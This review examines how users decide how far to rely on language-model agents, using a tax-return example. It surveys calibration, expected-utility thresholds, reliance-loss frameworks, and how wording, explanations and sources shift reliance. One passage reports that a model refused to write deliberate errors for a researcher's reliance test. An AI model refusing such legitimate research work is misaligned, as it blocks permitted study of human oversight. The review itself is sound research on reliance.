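# How users decide how far to rely on language model agents that know more or less than they do

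## What does it mean to rely on an agent to the right degree?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A language model agent uses such a model, along with tools such as web search or a spreadsheet, to carry out a task for a user in several steps. People give these agents work they could not do as well themselves, or could not do at all, and then have to decide how far to rely on the results. This is difficult because the user and the agent know different things, and because most users have little evidence of how good the agent is at the task.

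The owner of a small shop in the United States might have an agent prepare her federal tax return. She is a sole proprietor, so the shop's profit goes on her personal return. The agent can draw on far more tax law than she can. But nobody has told it that she uses the delivery van for family errands at weekends, or that part of a large payment in December was a deposit she later refunded. She also plans to ask the bank for a loan in spring, and she would rather pay a little too much tax than get a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Neither she nor the agent knows exactly how good the agent is at returns like this one.

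### Three gaps in knowledge

The case involves gaps in knowledge of the subject, of the user's situation and aims, and of the agent's competence. These gaps are worth distinguishing because progress in AI affects them differently.

The gap in subject knowledge has widened quickly because agents have improved while their users have changed little. In late 2026 agents write software, do research and prepare documents, often in dozens of steps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes public models as improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the METR update, the strongest models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of tasks they can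 finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Vendors already sell agents for tax work. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a product that prepares returns for accounting firms, whose staff then review them.

Tests on tax returns show the same trend. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best models of the time calculated fewer than a third of 51 simplified personal returns correctly, even when given all the necessary facts. In *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab that tested models of autumn 2026, the best model got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases, even though the agent also had to ask for some of the facts. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the improvement is clear.

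The kinds of errors also seem to have changed. The models of 2025 used the wrong tax tables and miscalculated. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which covers mainly corporate tax, calculation was the easiest category for nearly every model, with a top score of 87.97%. The hardest categories were preparing filings and working out which rules and rulings apply, where no model scored above 74%. A shop owner can catch a wrong sum with a calculator but is much less likely to notice that the agent applied the wrong rule.

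Knowing more tax law does not by itself tell an agent about the user's situation, such as the weekend errands or the returned deposit. DAPLab's test includes this problem. The agent receives only some of the facts in each case, and a simulated taxpayer has the rest but answers only the specific question the agent asks. An agent that does not notice a missing fact will leave it out or make it up. METR gives a related warning about its own results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, so METR advises comparing an agent with a new hire or a freelancer who has little context.

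This gap also includes what the user wants. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans a vacation with a language model. She knows roughly what she would enjoy, the model knows what trips are available, and a good plan needs both. The model can ask her, but people dislike answering questions. The shop owner's wish to avoid a letter from the IRS is also a preference that the agent may not know unless it asks. It could know the whole tax code and still choose a more aggressive return than she wants.

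The gap about competence is different, because perhaps nobody has the missing knowledge. General rankings help only a little. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Averages also hide much variation between cases. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More recent models are similarly uneven. Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the most tax returns perfectly in DAPLab's test, made errors on the deduction for medical and dental expenses at 5.2 times its average rate. On one public question about state taxes, the models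 that Vals AI ranks second and third overall both scored zero, while GPT 5.5, which got only 21.76% of the test questions fully right, scored 76.5%.

So even an owner who had memorised the benchmark tables would not know how well the agent would do on her return. Large organisations struggle with this too. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS collects unreliable data on how its chatbots perform, which limits its ability to judge whether they work.

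### Trust, reliance and delegation

Engineers and psychologists faced the same problem earlier with autopilots and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation too much and miss its errors, from disuse, in which they neglect automation that would have helped them. They attributed much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) made appropriate reliance the goal of design. As an example of misuse, they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

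Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will do well. Reliance is behaviour, such as adopting the agent's answer or letting its work stand. Trust makes reliance more likely, but time, effort and confidence in one's own ability also affect it. The shop owner may distrust the agent and still file the return it prepared because the deadline is that night, or trust it and still pay an accountant because the bank wants an accountant's signature. A trusting disposition also does not always make people careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is one old experiment on simpler machines, but it is a reason not to infer reliance from a questionnaire about trust.

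People can rely on an agent by consulting it or by delegating to it. A shop owner consults the agent if she asks whether she can deduct the van and then decides for herself, and delegates if she hands over the decision or the work, such as the whole tax return. Most of the evidence concerns consultation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used a multi-step protocol, in which a person can answer before and after seeing the advice. It is unclear how far such findings apply to an owner who delegates her return, because she never forms her own opinion on most of its lines.

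Delegation also changes what counts as good work, because she accepts or rejects many answers at once. In DAPLab's test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on individual fields, at 91.9%, but no model completed more than 64.0% of returns without an error in a checked field. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome in 81.8% of cases, so in at least 17.8% of cases it got the outcome right despite an error elsewhere in the return, which makes a plausible refund weak evidence that the return is sound.

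Users who delegate work to an agent remain responsible for it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the human in an exchange with a model can be accountable, however capable the model becomes. In preliminary guidelines, the IRS calls on tax firms to exercise due diligence on AI outputs, according to Gaetano (2026), in *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*.

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in the usual way, as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, also count delegating to a system when such delegation is undesirable as over-reliance. The usual definitions let an experimenter who knows the right answers measure reliance by counting, but this means judging users by facts they could not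 have known. Suppose an agent is right on 99 of 100 routine questions and the user can't tell which answer is wrong. Accepting all 100 answers may well be her best policy, but it would still count as one act of over-reliance. Ignoring a wild guess that happened to be correct would likewise count as under-reliance.

Over-reliance is better defined as relying on the agent more than serves the user's aims, given what she can know, and under-reliance as relying on it less than that. On this definition, a sensible decision can turn out badly without being a mistake. But an observer needs to know the user's aims and information, as well as the right answer, before calling her reliance wrong.

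### Calibration and discrimination

An agent could help the owner by giving a numerical confidence with each answer. How useful that number is depends on the agent's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, case by case.

Suppose the agent answers ten questions about the return, gives 70% confidence each time, and gets seven right. It is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the three errors, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Now suppose another agent also gets seven right, but gives 100% confidence on five answers, all correct, and 40% on the other five, two of which are correct. This agent is calibrated too, and the user can find all three errors by checking only the five answers given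 at 40%.

An agent's confidence can also discriminate between correct and wrong answers without being calibrated. The agent might say 99% on its seven correct answers and 95% on its three wrong ones. A user who knew this pattern could tell the correct answers from the wrong ones every time, but one who took the numbers at face value would expect hardly any errors.

Lee and See call a user's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and say it has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in capability. They add that trust can be more or less specific to particular parts of the automation. If a tax agent is better at sums than at choosing which rules apply, a user with a single level of trust in it is likely to trust it too little on the sums or too much on the rules.

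Ten answers are far too few to establish whether an agent is calibrated. Even if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time in the long run, it will get exactly seven of ten right only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. The owner files one return a year, so she will learn little about the agent's calibration from her own experience unless she can check many separate answers within each return.

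### Expected utility

Whether to act on an answer depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. Decision theorists combine the two with expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Say the agent proposes a deduction and is 70% confident, with good calibration, that the rules allow it. If it is right, the owner saves $300. If it is wrong, penalties, interest and an accountant's time leave her $500 worse off than if she had never claimed. Leaving the deduction out gains and costs nothing. (A real return must also meet legal standards for what a taxpayer may claim, which this small bet ignores.) With dollars as the measure of utility, claiming is worth

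0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 500 = 210 − 150 = 60,

which is better than zero. In general, with a gain G, a loss L and a probability p that the agent is right, relying on it beats declining when p is greater than L / (G + L). Here the threshold is 500/800, or 62.5%.

Utility need not be proportional to dollars. If the shop is short of cash, losing $500 might be as bad for the owner as gaining $800 would be good. Claiming is then worth 210 − 240 = −30, and the threshold rises to about 73%. An owner short of cash would be over-relying by claiming the deduction, and one with money to spare would be under-relying by refusing it, whatever the IRS later decides.

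The same bet can show how much discrimination is worth in dollars. Suppose the ten questions are ten such deductions, each with $300 to gain and $500 to lose, and the owner has money to spare. With the agent that says 70% every time, she claims all ten and gains 7 × 300 − 3 × 500 = $600. With the agent that says 100% on five and 40% on five, she claims only the five rated 100% and gains $1,500. With the agent that says 99% and 95%, she again claims all ten and gains $600 if she takes those numbers at face value. If she had seen enough of its record to set her cutoff between the two numbers, she would claim only the seven good deductions and gain $2,100.

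## How can over-reliance and under-reliance be measured?

Researchers usually measure reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). Both counts can be high even for a user who makes the best possible use of what she knows.

Suppose the shop owner and her tax agent disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty questions are about tax rules, where the agent is right 80% of the time. Forty are about events in the shop, where the agent is right 30% of the time. The owner knows these rates but has no other way to judge any single answer. Her best policy is to accept the agent's answers about tax rules and keep her own about the shop. She can then expect 48 right answers about tax rules and 28 about the shop, or 76 in total. She can also expect to accept 12 wrong answers from the agent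 about tax rules and reject 12 right ones about the shop. Under the usual definition, these are 12 acts of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, although no other policy open to her scores higher.

### Grading the result or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual approach outcome-graded reliance. In its example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, then one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading requires the loan officer to accept the advice in one case and reject it in the other, though the officer had no way to tell them apart.

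They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's answer when she can expect it to be better than her own. What she can expect depends on what she knows. She may know only the AI's overall record, or she may also know that it does badly on certain cases, or that its "yes" is more dependable than its "no". Accepting the same answer can therefore be reasonable for one user and careless for another who knows more.

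People can also get a perfect outcome grade and still perform poorly. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when. Both accept its answer when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves, so both rely on it almost perfectly. Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake gets 55%. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers either grade the strategy or drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure how well the person and the AI do together.

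Most experimenters have done neither. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments take the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer with the truth. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which also considers the person's first answer. The remaining two take the dominance view, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The views classify the same behaviour differently:

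| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
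| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but beneficial over-reliance under the dominance view. The appropriateness view excludes cases in which the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

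*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the two scores that the appropriateness view produces. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Two scores are more informative than a single count, but they still judge each choice by whether the advice turned out to be right. The shop owner's best policy scores 48/60, or 80%, on the first and 28/40, or 70%, on the second. An experimenter who took 100% as the target on both would wrongly conclude that the shop owner could do better.

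### A benchmark for the best possible choice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to calculate how good a person's strategy for relying on AI is. It starts from a contradiction in the experimental literature. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too rarely. But when researchers count errors in the usual way, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed the AI too often.

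The framework has three roles: a person who answers without help, an AI that answers, and a decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks one of them. The decision-maker can be the same person who gave the unaided answer. Her choice matters only when the answers differ, so her reliance level is

γ = Pr(she picks the AI's answer | the two answers differ).

Guo and colleagues compare her with a rational decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. The rational baseline, R₀, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who has to choose one source and follow it every time. In the example, always following the agent scores 60 and always following herself scores 40, so R₀ is 60. The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who looks at each case before choosing, which is 76 here. The difference,

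Δ = R − R₀ = 16,

is the most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case. Cases in which the owner and the agent agree add the same amount to every score, so they do not affect this difference.

The appropriate reliance level is that of the rational decision-maker. In the example it is 60%, because she follows the agent only on the 60 questions about tax rules. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. But people with the same reliance level can get very different scores, depending on which answers they accept, so the framework includes a restricted benchmark, Rᵐ(γ), the best expected score at a given reliance level. It is found by ranking cases from largest expected improvement to smallest when the AI's answer replaces the person's own, then accepting the AI's answers in that order until the reliance level reaches γ.

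If B is the person's actual score, her shortfall against the benchmark has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by Δ expresses it as a share of the possible gain, so researchers can compare experiments with different scales. The table below gives the example's losses before dividing by Δ.

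| Owner's policy | Reliance level | Score | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the agent on tax rules only | 60% | 76 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the agent | 100% | 60 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Follow it on a random 60% of questions | 60% | 52 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Follow it on all tax rules and half the shop questions | 80% | 68 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
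| Follow it on a random 80% of questions | 80% | 56 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

An owner who follows the agent on a random 60% of questions has the right reliance level but the worst score in the table. She loses 24 points, all of it discrimination loss. That is 1.5 times the possible gain of 16 points, and she would have done better by always following the agent. Another owner accepts all the agent's answers about tax rules and half of its answers about the shop. No other choice of cases would score higher at her reliance level, so her whole loss of 8 points, half the possible gain, comes from relying too much.

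Simpler measures can misjudge reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria for excessive reliance, one of which is that people accept advice more often than the system is right. The agent is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements. By that criterion, an owner who accepts a random 60% and scores 52 is not relying too much, but the owner who accepts 80% and scores 68 is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that an acceptance rate alone reveals little about accuracy. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

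Distance from the appropriate reliance level can also be misleading, because the same distance can lead to very different losses. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoffs. If the agent were right on 48% of the questions about the shop instead of 30%, an owner who accepted half of those answers would still be 20 percentage points above the appropriate level, but she would lose 0.8 points instead of 8.

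### Whose information counts?

The split between the two losses is not enough to determine what a user should do. The owner who accepts a random 60% of the agent's answers could avoid all her losses by learning to separate tax rules from events in the shop. If she cannot learn this, she should follow the agent more often, since accepting a random 80% of its answers scores 56 and accepting all of them scores 60. If she accepts them all, she would count as over-relying under the framework, with a reliance loss of 16, even though this is the best policy available to her.

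This happens because the benchmark of 76 assumes that she can tell the questions apart. If she can't, the best score she can expect is 60, and she loses nothing by always following the agent. Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark from everything the experiment shows a participant, including details she may not know how to interpret. That is useful for finding out how much training or a clearer display could improve people's results. But if over-reliance means relying on the agent more than serves the user's aims, given what she can know, the benchmark should include only information she can use. An accountant and a shop owner would then need different benchmarks for a tax return, even if they saw the same page.

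Estimating the benchmark from data is also difficult when every case is unique. If the cases are long texts, a rational decision-maker fitted to the results can memorise which answer was right each time, so decisions are again graded by hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group, checking on held-out data that the groups are not too small. They use the upper bound for their main results and report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

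### What the framework found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from 2019 to 2021 in which an AI gave one recommendation per case. The results therefore concern advice from older systems rather than work by agents.

In the first, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The original paper ranked several kinds of AI assistance by people's accuracy and by how often they accepted the advice. The reanalysis showed that participants in every condition with an explanation would have done better by always following the AI. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by also considering the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and an AI do better together than either does alone.

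Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people with advice did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely. In the reanalysis, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, so helping them see which answers to doubt would have addressed a larger problem than telling them to trust the AI less.

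Fogliato and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction at the start, and others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original paper found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is the least secure of the three results because the appendix, which repeats the analysis with the lower bound, describes their reliance loss as higher.

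Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, gives a similar split. It uses the rate at which people follow right advice (the hit rate) and the rate at which they follow wrong advice (the false alarm rate). From these it derives discrimination, d′, and response bias, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

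where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero. A positive c means that they tend to reject advice, and a negative c that they tend to accept it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 paper on decision support, warns that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement do not reveal such a tendency.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets, some from the same three papers, containing more than 41,000 decisions. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and a c of about 0.63, which is a marked tendency to reject advice. They also imply that people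 under-relied on the AI on average, following it in about 29% of disagreements although it was right in about 62% of them.

The best way to improve reliance varied between tasks. In the hotel review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice, and a general effort to reduce over-reliance would have made their results worse. For sentiment in book reviews, people and the AI were both accurate and response bias was close to neutral, so only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have helped much.

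Berger and colleagues also tested having a person and the AI answer independently, so that nobody has to judge advice. If the two disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why over-reliance and under-reliance need separate measures. Adding explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance, as usually defined, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an AI is usually right, people can raise this rate by accepting more of its advice, right or wrong, without getting better at spotting its errors.

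### Measuring reliance on an agent's work

Most experiments on reliance differ from the shop owner's situation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. Most measured one-off interactions rather than how reliance changes over time. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Seven studies found that attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect, five found a negative effect and six found no clear effect. Because the tasks and measures varied so much, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement comes from the interventions themselves.

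Delegation also conflicts with Guo and colleagues' assumption that a person has her own answer and considers the AI's before choosing. This is rarely true of an owner who delegates her whole tax return. A researcher could ask her to fill in the return first, but that would defeat the purpose of delegating and might change how she relies on the agent. The researcher could instead compare the agent's return with the one she would otherwise have filed, perhaps one prepared by an accountant. The framework permits this because the human answer can come from someone other than the decision-maker. The comparison would show whether the agent's return was better, but not whether she had good reason to expect that.

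The framework also limits her to choosing one answer or the other, but in practice she can correct a line, ask for a source, or send the work back with a new fact. Its payoff depends only on the chosen answer and the truth, so it leaves out the hours she saves by not checking. A measure of reliance for agents would have to count those hours. Otherwise it would treat every unchecked error as a failure, however long the error would have taken to find.

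Ibrahim and colleagues discuss similar difficulties with language models in a revised version of their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. In a long conversation, there is no single moment when the user accepts the model's advice. A reply can also be partly right, and a request for personal advice may have no correct answer. They propose measuring how much of the model's text survives in the user's final draft, how its influence builds up over a conversation, and whether the user checks sources. These measures describe behaviour well, but none of them is enough on its own to show that the behaviour was a mistake, since a user may keep every word of a draft because it is good.

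They also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. This works for tasks with no correct answer, but it has the same problem of judging reliance in hindsight.

Measuring what users check may be a better way to apply the idea of two losses to delegated work. Suppose a return has 50 lines with three errors on average, and the owner has time to check ten lines. Ten of the lines depend on facts that only she knows, and these contain two of the three errors on average. If she recognises every error she looks at, she can expect to find two errors by checking those ten lines, but only 0.6 by checking ten at random. The difference of 1.4 errors is the discrimination loss from checking at random, since she checks the same number of lines either way. Whether ten is the right number is a separate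 question about her level of reliance, and the answer depends on the value of her time and the harm the remaining errors would do.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply signal detection to this kind of checking. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, and their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates. For them, over-reliance is a standard of checking too lenient for the stakes. In the simplest version of their formula, a user should change a line when the evidence against it is stronger than

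(probability that a line is right / probability that it is wrong) × (cost of changing a right line / cost of missing an error).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear when a line is wrong than when it is right. If one line in 20 is wrong, there are 19 right lines for every wrong one. If a needless change costs the owner $50 and a missed error $500, the threshold for changing a line is 19 × 50/500 = 1.9, so weak evidence is enough. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 19, and she should leave the line alone unless the evidence is strong.

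A tester can measure over-reliance and under-reliance by planting errors in an agent's draft alongside statements that are surprising but true. Both are needed, because someone who rejects everything would get full marks on a test that counts only the errors caught. Peh and colleagues use code to insert the errors after the model has written its draft, because the model refused to state falsehoods when told to. When they gave the same model a draft containing errors and the source material, it corrected every error in each of 15 runs. Someone who is allowed to have the model check the draft could therefore score well without being able to spot errors herself.

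## How do wording, explanations and sources change reliance?

The shop owner can't look up how often her agent is right about deductions, so she can judge it only by how sure its answers sound, how long they are, what reasons it gives and whether it links to the IRS website. People treat such features as signs of competence. A feature helps them only if it is more or less common in right answers than in wrong ones, and if they adjust their reliance in the right direction and by about the right amount.

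### Does confident wording carry information?

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how much a reader can learn from hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "might". In May 2026 they asked five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. They did not ask the models to express confidence, so the hedges were those an ordinary user would see. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

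A hedge was therefore about 2.2 times as common in wrong answers. If the same rates held for a tax agent that is wrong on 20% of questions (odds of 1 to 4), a hedge would raise the odds of an error to about 2.2 to 4, a probability of 36%. The absence of a hedge would lower the probability only to about 17%, because most wrong answers have no hedge either. So the shop owner has good reason to check hedged answers, but little reason to trust an answer more because it has no hedge.

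Researchers often summarise discrimination with the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect discrimination gives an AUC of 1, while an agent that says 70% every time has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The earlier tax agent that rated five answers at 100% and five at 40% has an AUC of 0.86. The wording of the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected had an AUC of 0.56.

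They also asked each question with a key detail missing. The models asked for the detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of these cases. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Their wrong answers contained hedges about as often as they did for the complete questions, and only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. So an agent that has to guess how the shop owner uses her van may sound as sure as one that knows.

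Very confident wording was a slightly better guide to accuracy in some older models. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models from 2024 to express certainty or uncertainty with each answer to a multiple-choice question. When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, such as "I am 100% sure it is", it was wrong 11% of the time, compared with about 19% for all its English answers. Strong wording was no guide in the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, which was wrong on 36% of its strongly worded English answers and about 33% of all its English answers.

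GPT-4o made more errors of this kind in the other four languages. The share of strongly worded answers that were wrong ranged from 15% in Japanese to 18% in Mandarin. Its wording also followed the habits of each language. In Mandarin, 80% of its expressions were strong, while in Japanese 59% were weak.

### How people read confidence and length

A model can have useful information about its own reliability that does not show in its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of them now old. Across the two main experiments, 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the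 model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and did not show participants these probabilities. They picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. People's confidence in the answers was also further from the models' accuracy than the models' internal confidence was. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

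In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the model's explanations. The explanations began with a phrase like "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and they were long, short or missing. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words). But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

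An answer's length can depend on things unrelated to its accuracy. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, answers to medical questions were about 45% longer when the prompt identified the asker as a patient, physician or researcher. If tax agents behave similarly, a shop owner who mentions that she owns a shop may get a longer and more convincing answer that is no more likely to be correct.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where the wording a participant saw happened to match the model's confidence, unsure when it was low and sure when it was high. In these judgments, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because this simulation reused existing responses, it doesn't show how people would treat a model whose wording always matched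 its confidence.

The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate, probably because they had no better source of answers than the model. On the multiple-choice questions they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who knows nothing about a question with four options should accept an answer with only a 40% chance of being right, because a guess has a 25% chance. Matched wording is worth more to the shop owner than it was to these participants, because she can leave out a doubtful deduction or pay an accountant to check it.

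The same degree of confidence can also affect people differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on tentatively worded replies more in Japanese than in English. One plausible reason is that Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt.

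Rathi and colleagues multiply people's reliance on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives a risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The study did not observe people accepting these wrong answers, because participants saw only the beginnings of replies and the error rates came from other questions. The figures also apply only to strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a hedge that makes English speakers cautious may not have the same effect when translated.

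Most answers contain no expression of confidence unless someone prompts the model for one. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on such plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. This makes plain wording a particular problem, because most wrong answers in the tests by Sadi and colleagues are also worded plainly.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the user something to examine, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers prepared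 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
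| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When a response had both an explanation and sources, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer. People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

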